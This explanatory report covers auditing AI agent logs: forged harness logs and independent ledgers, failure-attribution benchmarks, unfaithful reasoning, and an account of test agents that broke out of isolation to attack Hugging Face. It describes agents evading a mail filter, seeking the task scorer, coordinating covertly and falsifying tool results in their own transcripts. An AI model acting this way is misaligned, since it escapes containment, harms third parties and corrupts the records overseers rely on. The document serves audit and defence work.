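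Zhao gives an invented example in which a company's signed agent log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's log lists four such emails from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao leaves the case open until another record shows who sent the email. The last explanation would have been easy to rule out if the agent had its own account.

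### Sixteen frameworks with one writer

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested these problems on real agent software. They first examined the code of sixteen open-source frameworks for coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three had only an append-only log that the harness itself wrote, and the other thirteen had nothing of the kind.

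A language model read the code and had to quote the relevant lines for every verdict. A model from another company gave the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and also found none that qualified. Claude Code wasn't in the sample because its source isn't public. Storing a log somewhere else doesn't add a second writer. In Anthropic's hosted service, for example, the session log is outside the harness, but the harness still writes the events.

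Dai and colleagues then made a harness write false log entries. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding tool, and ran the tool 28 times. In 14 runs, modified code left the model's reply out of the log. In the other 14, it added a statement that all the tests had passed, which the model had never written. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had computed it from the false entries.

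They also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a reply contains several, SWE-agent rejects all of them and prompts the model to send just one. Neither the rejected reply nor the rejection appears in the log. In 28 ordinary runs with GPT-5.5, the saved logs lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, and 19 runs had at least one call missing. Most of the missing calls came from replies with several calls, and others included a setting that SWE-agent doesn't accept.

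The refused calls never ran, so the logs could still be right about what happened to the files. But an investigator using them to find out what the model had tried to do would get a wrong answer and see no gap in the log. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs with an outside record and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them SWE-agent's. A reader can't tell from a log alone whether it is misleading.

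### What readers could tell from the log

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could still notice that something was wrong. They had five harnesses work on each of fourteen software faults twice, then gave the 140 logs to three language models. Each model had to identify the fault, quote its evidence and judge whether anyone had altered the log. The researchers also gave the models the output of the failing test and the final change to the code, neither of which came from the harness.

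To study alterations, the researchers copied 115 logs and changed one thing in each copy. They removed a message, rewrote one (for example, turning a failed test into a pass) or added a fabricated one. They kept improving the alterations until a model that saw both versions side by side couldn't pick the altered one significantly more often than chance, so the results apply to careful forgeries.

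| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence it considered corroborated | Evidence actually corroborated | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

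The models were good at naming the fault when they had the logs. With only the finished code, none of them named it in more than 17% of runs, so the logs were clearly useful.

The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. Dai and colleagues counted a quotation as corroborated if it came from anything except the agent's own words, which is generous because it includes tool results that the harness had logged. Even so, all three models overestimated their share of corroborated evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Before the runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers predicted that Claude Sonnet 5's gap would be at least 10 points, and it was 30. If the bank asks a model to summarise an incident from a log, the bank shouldn't rely on the model's account of how well supported the summary is.

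Gemini caught the most altered logs, but it also flagged two in five clean ones. The readers' rates become less useful still when alterations are rare. Suppose that 1 log in 100 is altered and the bank uses the reader with the fewest false alarms, which flags 49% of altered logs and 5% of clean ones:

```
10,000 logs:      100 altered          9,900 clean
Flagged:          49% of 100 = 49      5% of 9,900 = 495
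Correct flags:    49 / (49 + 495) = 9%
```

At 2,000 letters a day, the bank's staff would get about 109 flags. Ten of these would be correct, and another ten altered logs would not be flagged. If fewer than 1 in 100 logs were altered, an even smaller share of the flags would be correct.

Omissions were especially hard to spot. Dai and colleagues gave two of the models the logs from aider's false runs and asked directly whether each log was faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called honest logs unfaithful more often than incomplete ones. Both models did better with the invented sentence about the tests, which Claude Sonnet 5 caught in all 14 logs. But when asked only what happened in the run, Claude Sonnet 5 had repeated that sentence as the agent's report every time.

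If a harness leaves out a message that nothing else in the log refers to, no reader can detect the omission from the log alone, though newer models may well detect more in other cases.

### How a second writer works

Dai and colleagues borrow the legal term "hearsay" for a log that nothing independent of its writer confirms. Their remedy is to have separate software record the same run. A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so they placed recording software at both points. One part logs every request to the model and every reply, and the other logs every program the harness starts and every file it changes. The harness can't write to the resulting record, which they call the ledger.

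A program then compares the ledger with the harness's log. A message found only in the ledger was omitted from the log, and one found only in the log was invented or rewritten. The comparison needs a few rules for each log format, including exceptions for text that the harness legitimately adds.

This caught all 28 of aider's false logs. In the most convincing test, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules before running three harnesses with GPT-5.5, a model they hadn't used when writing the rules. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm on 84 clean logs. (It did report missing messages in 15 of the clean logs, but those were the tool calls that SWE-agent had really dropped.)

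Fixing the rules before a test matters because anyone can reduce false alarms by adding exceptions after seeing the results. In an earlier test, the program found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions that the researchers had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs. Exceptions added afterwards reduced that to one. The figure from the later test, whose rules were fixed first, is therefore much better evidence. The program also flagged all 199 clean logs that the researchers compared with the ledger of a different task, so the rules weren't too lenient to flag anything.

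Even with no false alarms in 84 logs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.5%, assuming the runs were independent. At that rate, if 1 log in 100 were altered, only about 22% of flags would be right. That is better than 9%, and each flag also points to a particular message, so somebody can check it quickly.

Dai and colleagues also tried to defeat their own system by giving a model the rules and the ledger and asking it to add a false message to each of 100 logs. The system caught all 65 messages with new wording. It missed the other 35, which repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, because it checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence. A stricter version, repaired after the first 50 attempts, caught all of the next 50 but flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness.

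A harness can also give the model false information. In 11 runs, altered code changed a failed test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log, so the ledger's copy of the model's messages also contained the false result. The other half of the ledger still had the test program's exit code, a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded. The exit codes exposed all 11 cases, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. Similarly, the bank's harness could swap one customer's record for another before passing it to the model. The log and the model's messages would agree, and only the database's own log would differ.

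### What the ledger misses

One team ran all the tests, which covered five coding harnesses and fourteen tasks of at most seven minutes each. Agents that write letters or work for days may leave logs that are harder to compare.

The ledger also lacks the text of a run's last tool result. That result never goes back to the model, so it isn't in the ledger's copy of the model's messages. The system does have an exit code for the program that produced the result. One of the two alterations the system missed with GPT-5.5 was in such a result.

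The program also can't check the prompts that a harness writes, because nothing outside the harness recorded what they should have been. Suppose employee 4417 at the bank types customer number 20817 and a fault in the harness changes it to 20871 before the model receives the request. The log and the ledger would both contain the wrong number, and an investigator would blame the employee. The bank can avoid this if the screen where employees type their requests keeps its own copy of them.

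### Who should run the second writer

Zhao recommends naming a second writer to record every kind of action that matters, and regularly comparing that writer's record with the agent's. The bank already has most of the systems this requires.

| Action | Second writer at the bank | Team in charge | What it needs to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a record | Customer database | Data | Query, record number, agent and job |
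| Approving a letter | Authorisation server | Identity | Approver, time and a hash of the letter |
| Sending an email | Mail gateway | IT | Recipient, time, job and a hash of the email |
| Calling the model | Logging proxy between harness and model | Security | Each message, or a hash of it |
| Laying out a letter | The layout service | The supplier | Job and hashes of the draft and the finished document |

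Approvals show why it matters which system writes the log. In Zhao's hypothetical case, the agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the authorisation server has no permission on file that covers it. The company's policy required permission from the server, so the email broke the policy even if the user confirmed it.

Separate teams protect the bank against an engineer who wants to hide a mistake, because that engineer can't edit the other teams' logs. They offer much less protection if senior managers want to hide something, since every team in the table except the supplier's reports to them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". It recommends that every audit opinion include a grade for the auditor's independence, based on who the auditor works for, which systems it runs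 on and where its evidence comes from. A bank that used a second copy of its agent's model to check the agent's log would do badly on all three.

The model supplier's stored copies of calls can sometimes be used to check the log. Dai and colleagues retrieved the supplier's copies of all 708 model calls from the main GPT-5.5 test, and each matched the ledger exactly. In later runs with two other harnesses, they could get copies of only 426 of 584 calls. Some suppliers keep no lasting copies, so the bank should find out what its supplier stores and for how long. Dai and colleagues accept that, without an outside copy, the ledger can only be used to check whether the operator's own records are consistent.

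Every outside service could also sign a receipt. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service an agent calls should record what it received and returned, sign this record with its own key, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a transparency log. The agent's operator couldn't forge a receipt without the service's key. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time. If the layout service issued receipts, the bank could use hashes alone to show which draft the service had received and which document it had returned.

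Figuera acknowledges several limits. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt. A service can collude with the operator, and a transparency log can return only ten of twenty receipts. Services also have little reason to take part, and none was doing so when Figuera wrote. For the bank's letter, receipts from the database and the mail server would add little independent evidence, because the bank runs both.

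### What the second record costs in privacy

Delay and storage are minor problems. The recording software in *Hearsay* added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needed 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked. As stored, it took up 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step.

Privacy is a bigger problem, because a complete ledger of the model's messages creates the risks of a full log in a second place. Another team can read the text, and the bank has to delete every customer's data twice.

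Zhao suggests that the second record should contain only the fields needed to check a particular rule. To find emails missing from the agent's log, the mail gateway needs to record only the recipient, the time and the job's reference. With a keyed hash of the text, it could also detect changes to the text without keeping a readable copy. The investigator would still need the text to see whose balance was in it. Dai and colleagues compared the text itself, so their detection rates may not apply to a ledger of hashes, where a harmless difference in spacing could look like an alteration.

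*Who Audits Whom* recommends limiting tamper evidence to the records that an audit depends on. At the bank, these would be the lookups, approvals and emails, and perhaps, for a few weeks, the model's messages.

### What sealing still achieves

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that organisations that deploy agents make their logs tamper-evident and protect them. This is still good advice, even though tamper evidence can't correct an entry that was false from the start. Nobody knew the lookup had gone wrong when the bank's harness logged it on 12 October, so nobody had a reason to change the entry until the customer called two days later. If the bank had anchored the log on the 12th, an engineer who edited it on the 14th would have left evidence of the change.

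Sealing also stops the bank from later changing its account of what happened. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines "agent nonrepudiation" as a guarantee that nobody, including the operator, can later deny or alter a recorded action without a checker noticing. The guarantee covers which agent acted, the action's input and output, and its place in the sequence. It applies only to what the software logged at the time. If the bank's sealed log shows that record 20871 was returned, the bank can't tell the other Mrs Okafor a year later that nobody opened her record.

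The second writer's record also needs a seal, because someone could edit both records to match. Dai and colleagues chained the entries in their ledger and had a public service timestamp the latest one. A manager who wanted to falsify the letter's history would then have had to change both records before the next timestamp.

If the bank anchors its logs once a night, anyone with enough access can rewrite the afternoon's entries until that night's anchor. Anchoring every 100 entries would shorten this window to about a minute during working hours. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that an operator can also delay an anchor deliberately, so someone outside the team that runs the agents should get an alert when one is late.

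## What a log can show about causes

Suppose the database, the mail gateway and the other second writers all confirm the harness's log, so the bank has a complete and true record of the wrong letter. The record shows that the correspondence agent left the customer number, 20817, out of its message to the sub-agent, which then found the wrong Mrs Okafor. An engineer, a lawyer and the head of mortgage correspondence could still each give a different cause for the letter, and all three could be right.

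### Four kinds of cause

| Kind of cause | At the bank | Where to look | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last action before the harm | The agent emailed the document | Action log, mail gateway | Check account numbers in outgoing mail |
| The step that made the harm unavoidable | The message without the customer number, or a later check that the agent missed | Action log, plus a judgement about what should have happened | Require a customer number for every lookup |
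| The input that prompted that step | Perhaps a line in the agent's instructions | The model's full prompt, for the candidates | Reword the instructions |
| The decision to deploy | Someone put version 7 into use without testing shared surnames | System card, approval records | Test shared surnames before release |

The agent's last action, emailing the letter, is the easiest to find but explains the least, because the agent emails correct letters in the same way. To identify the step that made the harm unavoidable, the investigator has to judge what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and a log records only what did happen. The prompt shows all the input the model had when it wrote to the sub-agent, but not which part led it to drop the number. The decision to deploy the agent isn't in the action log because it came before the run.

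### Finding the decisive step

Most research on causes in agent logs concerns the second row of the table. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a "decisive error" by imagining a correction. They replace one mistaken action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps follow from the correction. If the run would then succeed, the error was decisive:

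```
Z(run) = 1 if the run fails, 0 if it succeeds

Step t is decisive if   Z(original run) = 1
                  and   Z(run with step t corrected) = 0
```

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. At the bank, that step is the message to the sub-agent, because the sub-agent would have retrieved the right record if the message had included the customer number.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule. They define the decisive step as the point at which failure becomes inevitable, so a mistake isn't decisive if a later step is still supposed to catch it. Suppose the agent's instructions tell it to compare the number on the returned record with the employee's number before drafting. The decisive step is then the draft, where the agent missed its last chance to notice the mistake. The log is identical in both cases, so the investigator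 also needs the instructions to choose between the two answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could find the decisive step. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems trying to answer everyday research questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. The best method for finding the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for finding the step was right in 14.2%. On the shorter logs, a model that read the whole log at once did worse than random guessing at finding the step. On logs of more than about 90 steps, every method scored close to zero.

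*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set models the broader task of finding every error in a trace and identifying its type. Annotators had marked 841 errors in 148 traces, and the best model correctly located and classified 11% of them. Some traces were too long for several of the models to read.

Later methods did better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, trained a small model on more than 2,000 failures whose causes they had found by rerunning failed jobs with one action corrected, or by planting faults in successful jobs. On Who&When, the model found the step that caused the failure in 21% of logs from a hand-built system and 37–43% of logs from automatically built systems. Chen and colleagues then built TraceElephant, a dataset of 220 failures with complete inputs as well as outputs. Their best method found the step in 30.3% of cases from the log alone,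 and in 33.3% when it could also rerun the agents.

Scores are much higher on tests with planted faults. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro has 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because scores on them are nearly perfect. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show that a model can score well on part of this dataset without investigating anything. In 310 of 311 runs of one agent, the written reasoning stopped at the planted error, so picking the last step with reasoning was enough to find it. Models trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added harmless reasoning to the later steps. Three general models without this training scored 56–59%.

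| Test | Failures | Origin of the faults | Best score for finding the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, first methods | 184 | Agents' own mistakes | 14.2% |
| TRAIL | 841 errors | Agents' own mistakes | 11% (place and type) |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Agents' own mistakes | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, one agent | 311 | Planted | 59% without special training |
| TelemetrySuffBench | 216 | Planted | 97.2% |

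The last test in the table is the closest to the bank's case. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) built jobs in which an agent had to update one particular record. They planted a reference to a different, valid record at one step, and every later step then worked correctly on the wrong record. With full logs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each found the step where the error began in 97.2% of cases, and the weakest of the five models did so in 33.8%. With only the fields that Zhu and Pu could map directly to OpenTelemetry's conventions, all five still noticed nearly every failure, but none found the origin in more than 0.5% of cases. They nearly always blamed the update to the wrong record, which corresponds to the email in the bank's case.

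The 97.2% figure is probably too high for real incidents. The same five models found the decisive step in only 10–24% of cases when given TraceElephant's logs with long requests cut to 3,000 characters.

### Why the step is hard to find

An error can look normal when it happens. In an example from AgenTracer, an agent fetched a sales file with the wrong date at step 2, but the mistake became visible only at step 11. One of the models given the log attributed the failure to a more obvious programming error at step 6.

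The cause of a failure is also harder to find when the log omits the agents' inputs. Chen and colleagues found that at least 21% of the Who&When cases couldn't be reliably settled from the agents' outputs alone. On their own data, removing the inputs and the description of the system cut the best log-only score from 30% to 17%. If the bank kept only the sub-agent's answers, an investigator might never learn that the correspondence agent had left out the number.

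There may also be more than one reasonable answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts independently labelled the same 289 logs and differed on the failure step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another considers it reasonable to start by writing code. The paper concludes that models look worse than they are because tests accept only one answer. That probably explains some of the low scores, but not the large improvement when models can see the inputs. A bank that uses a model to read its logs should ask for several candidate steps, with reasons for each.

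The bank should also let the model answer that the log is not enough to identify the cause. Zhu and Pu made pairs of runs with different origins but identical visible logs, so no reader could tell which origin was right. In the more detailed of these logs, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time, even though their instructions allowed them to say that the evidence was insufficient. Claude Opus 5 named a single origin in 12.5% of cases, and in none when told to rule out the alternatives before answering. The same instruction made GPT-5.6 Sol more cautious, but also raised the share of answerable questions it declined from 24% to 34%.

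### Looking up the input behind an action

Even after finding the step, the bank needs to know where its input came from. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a proposal from November, want the harness to make a record whenever it moves information from one place to another. An agent's information sits in its prompt, the history of the session, its long-term memory and the systems it acts on. They list eight kinds of transfer between these places:

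- reading something from outside
- putting together the prompt
- shortening the conversation
- writing to memory
- merging memories
- acting on an outside system
- restoring an earlier state
- delegating to a sub-agent

Each record would identify its inputs and outputs, with their hashes, sources and levels of trust. An investigator could follow these links back from an action. For the June letter with the wrong account number, the links would lead to a note in the agent's memory, and then to the March run that wrote it.

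The records would also cover changes that a log of tool calls misses. Suppose the harness dropped the customer number, 20817, when it shortened the conversation before the agent wrote to its sub-agent. The tool calls would look the same as if the model had omitted the number. A transfer record would list the identifiers before and after the shortening, so the investigator could see that the number had disappeared. This fault is realistic, since Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such shortening kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

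Some influences on a model's decisions aren't in the prompt. A model's server can keep intermediate calculations from earlier text to save time, and these may remain after the harness cancels part of a job. In one audit that Shah and Kathrotia cite, these leftover calculations changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the cancelled text was no longer in the request. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest recording which server session and stored calculations belonged to each restored state, where the supplier reveals this.

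Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 scripted runs, half with planted faults. Following the links backwards identified the step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 10.8% for OpenTelemetry-style traces and 16.7% for logs of tool calls. Without the links between pieces of information, the figure fell to 48.3%. Each record took well under a millisecond to make and averaged about 500 bytes. They designed both the faults and the records meant to reveal them, so the test shows that the links work for expected faults but doesn't show how well they would work on a live system.

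The links also show only what was available to the model. If the prompt contained the employee's request, the agent's instructions and two earlier letters, the records would link to all of them, and any could have led the model to leave out the number. Shah and Kathrotia also distinguish technical causes from legal or organisational responsibility. Tracing the fault to a line in the instructions wouldn't settle whether the person who wrote the line, the tester or the sponsor is responsible.

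### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the harness can log it if the supplier returns the full text rather than a summary. The bank's log might contain "The instructions ask for short messages, so the name will do." That would suggest that the instructions were the cause. If the reasoning didn't mention the instructions, the bank still couldn't rule them out.

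Experiments have found that models' explanations often leave out what influenced their answers. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but almost never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) put hints in questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

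OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) reports more encouraging results for newer models. Most of the leading models it tested were fairly, though not perfectly, easy to monitor through their reasoning. Reading the reasoning was more effective than watching only the actions, and longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. These results are consistent with the earlier experiments, because a hint can change an answer without any written reasoning, while a plan with several steps is harder to carry out without writing some of it down. Leaving out a customer number takes no planning, so the reasoning might well not explain it.

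Logged reasoning is still very useful for locating an error. When Xu and Gao removed it, the three general models' scores fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. The errors in their test were planted and often visible in the reasoning itself, so the drop may be smaller for real failures.

### Asking the agent why

An engineer at the bank might paste the log into a chat with the same model and ask why it left out the customer number. The model would generate a new answer from the question and the pasted text. It has no memory of the calculation that produced the original message, so it is in much the same position as any other reader of the log. The question also identifies which step to explain.

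A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong even when someone asks for it immediately, in the same conversation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the internal workings of an Anthropic model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

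A model may also judge its own work too leniently. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites experiments in which models saw the same false claim either as their own earlier thought or as text from a user, a tool or memory. They openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from one of those other sources. An agent's account of itself can still suggest explanations that nobody had considered, but the bank then has to test them.

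### Replaying the run with one change

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence just by reading a finished log. To test a suspected cause, engineers restore the agent and its surroundings to the moment before the step in question, change one part of what the model sees, and let the agent continue. They also run it without the change for comparison.

Suppose the suspect is a sentence in the bank's instructions, "Keep messages to other agents short." The engineers replace it with a harmless sentence of the same length, because a shorter prompt might itself make a difference. They run each version 100 times:

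```
Original sentence:   38 of 100 messages lack the customer number
Harmless sentence:    2 of 100 messages lack the customer number

(38 − 2) / 38 = 95%
```

If these were the true rates, at least 95% of the omissions under the original instructions would not have happened without the sentence. The omission that led to the wrong letter was very probably one of these, but the message might have lacked the number anyway. A single replay would have been very weak evidence, because a model's output is partly random.

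Replays can also show whether better testing would have stopped the release. The bank could run version 7 on letters to customers with shared surnames. If many of the letters went wrong, such a test would almost certainly have revealed the fault before release.

A restored copy may differ from the original in ways that are easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system whose tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from each using a fixed program instead of a model. The restored copies departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20% of the time. Copies of the same state always agreed with each other, so comparing them wouldn't have revealed the problem. The saved states left out the system's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once the researchers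 restored that too, every copy matched the original.

The bank can't restore everything this way. It rents its model, which the supplier may have changed or withdrawn. Even with the same settings, the supplier may be unable to reproduce an output exactly, and then the bank can only compare how often each result occurs over many runs. The customer's record may have changed since October, so the database would have to supply the old version. The mail server and the layout service need stand-ins, or the bank would send the wrong letter again.

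Correcting the prompt can also create a situation that could never have happened. Suppose the agent had saved a template containing the wrong balance before the replay starts. If the engineers correct only the prompt, they are testing an agent with a correct prompt and a template that exists only because of the mistake. To measure the mistake's full effect, they have to start the replay before the mistake or correct both the prompt and the template.

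### Intent and patterns over many runs

Some causes involve motive. In the earlier mail filter example, the blocked letter contained a wrong account number and a wrong balance. The bank's agent deleted the account number and resent the letter without correcting the balance. The agent may have been trying to get past the filter, or it may have misread the error message as a request to remove the number.

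The argument that a log can't show intent is strong for a single run. The same entries could appear whether or not the agent intended the result, and its written reasoning may leave out what influenced its actions. People also disagree about whether language models have intentions. If intent means a state of mind, more detailed logging of actions won't record it.

But the two explanations predict different behaviour when circumstances change, so the bank can test them with replays, as the UK AI Security Institute did after an incident in July 2026.

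| Change in the replay | If the agent misread the message | If it was trying to get past the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The error message explains that the letter contains another customer's data | It fetches the right record | It still removes only what the filter checks |
| The filter also checks balances, but its message stays the same | It still removes only the account number | It removes or disguises the balance as well |

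If, in several hundred varied runs, the agent removed whatever the filter checked and rarely corrected the letter, the bank could reasonably conclude that the agent was acting to get letters through. This conclusion is about what the agent's behaviour reliably aims at, so it doesn't require a view on whether the agent has experiences. The bank would be less certain that the same aim explains the original letter, since an agent with this tendency can also misread a message.

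Taken together, verdicts on many runs can show which agent causes failures most often, even when the individual verdicts are poor. On the hand-built system in Who&When, all three of the first methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, although they usually picked the wrong step in any one log.

The bank may not need to know the motive behind the wrong letter, because requiring a customer number for every lookup would prevent the mistake whatever the motive. The right fix for the filter problem does depend on the agent's motive. A clearer error message would help an agent that had misread the old one. But if the agent was working around the filter, a clearer message might only help it work out what to remove, so the bank should stop it from resending blocked letters and pass them to an employee instead.

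## What the records showed in actual incidents

The bank's wrong letter is an invented example, but since 2025 several organisations have had to reconstruct what real agents did. The most detailed public accounts come from AI companies and a government institute, which save full transcripts of their tests, including the model's written reasoning. Ordinary businesses have published much less.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

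In July 2026, OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once, each meant to work in isolation. Some of them reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI says that between 11 and 13 July agents ran code inside Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

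Faulty tasks were part of the cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from that group. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages in an internal service that supplied software packages, and they used it as a message board.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), relied on a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries and on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

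The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. To put events in order, the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours.

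### How the investigators counted the agents

Wijk and colleagues concluded that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. No single record contained either number.

Most entries on the board were fragments of files. After grouping the fragments, the investigators had 5,855 files and about 63,000 separate messages. OpenAI searched its transcripts for agents that had used the board and found 1,196, which overlapped with a smaller set it had already supplied. The investigators then had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read all the transcripts for signs of the attack, which produced the figure of 700.

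They also checked whether any agents were missing. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact tool call | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

With one failure in 100, agents missing from the transcripts could still have written up to about 5% of the messages. Some transcripts also had gaps, so the investigators estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

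On their second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later found that this set covered roughly 30% of the activity. The investigators did not learn until they received a larger set that agents had planted false tool results in their transcripts. An organisation that gives an outside investigator "the relevant logs" should therefore expect to be asked how it chose them.

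### Which agent was which

OpenAI had deliberately given many of its research workloads the same credential for the package service, so a login there couldn't show which agent was responsible. Similarly, the bank's database couldn't distinguish two agents that shared a key.

The agents made up names for themselves on the message board. At first, the investigators weren't sure that each name always referred to the same agent. They also thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They settled both points by matching messages to transcripts.

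The agents had trouble with identity too. On 13 July, one of them posted under another's name by mistake and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign their messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and signed a total of 429 messages. The signatures showed that a message came from whichever agent had first claimed the name, but nothing verified that first claim. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

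Delegation was just as informal. One agent with a large budget assigned work to hundreds of others, some of which passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work that came from this coordinator. OpenAI hadn't authorised any of this delegation, so an access token listing the official chain of delegation would have left the coordinator out. The investigators could reconstruct the chain because they had the text of the messages.

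During the cleanup, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. A registry of the agents OpenAI had meant to run wouldn't have included those accounts.

### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues took 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour and had a model label the motives in their written reasoning. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining | Agents |
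|---|---|
| Learning about the program that scored the tasks, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified the scoring program as the main motive for around 60% of the agents, and solutions or transcripts as the main motive for roughly 30%. OpenAI's report instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Most of the agents had both motives, so the two accounts differ largely on which was the main one.

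The agents' earlier behaviour supports the investigators. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the task. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they didn't simply submit these answers. In fact, OpenAI used no such check. An investigator with only a log of tool calls would have seen agents attacking another company when they already had their answers, and would have struggled to explain why. The agents' written reasoning revealed their mistaken belief about the scorer.

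A model's reasoning can leave out what influenced the model, but these agents showed less sign than usual of tailoring their reasoning to a reader. Many wanted to alter the record of their actions, but a search for agents trying to disguise their reasoning found none. The labels are weaker evidence because the investigators had no time to check them in detail.

### False results in the transcripts

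At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. Their automated search missed several others they knew about, so the real number is probably higher. They also couldn't rule out subtler changes.

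OpenAI's report acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their records, but says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both accounts could be true if the investigators received a different record. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publishing theirs, so they couldn't address the difference.

Hugging Face had its own records of what happened on its systems, which provided a second account of the attack itself. The investigators depended mostly on OpenAI's transcripts and the message board to learn what agents did inside OpenAI's test environment.

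### What the investigators couldn't establish

OpenAI had blocked access to the research model behind about 95% of the activity, so the investigators couldn't question it or replay its decisions. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each set of data.

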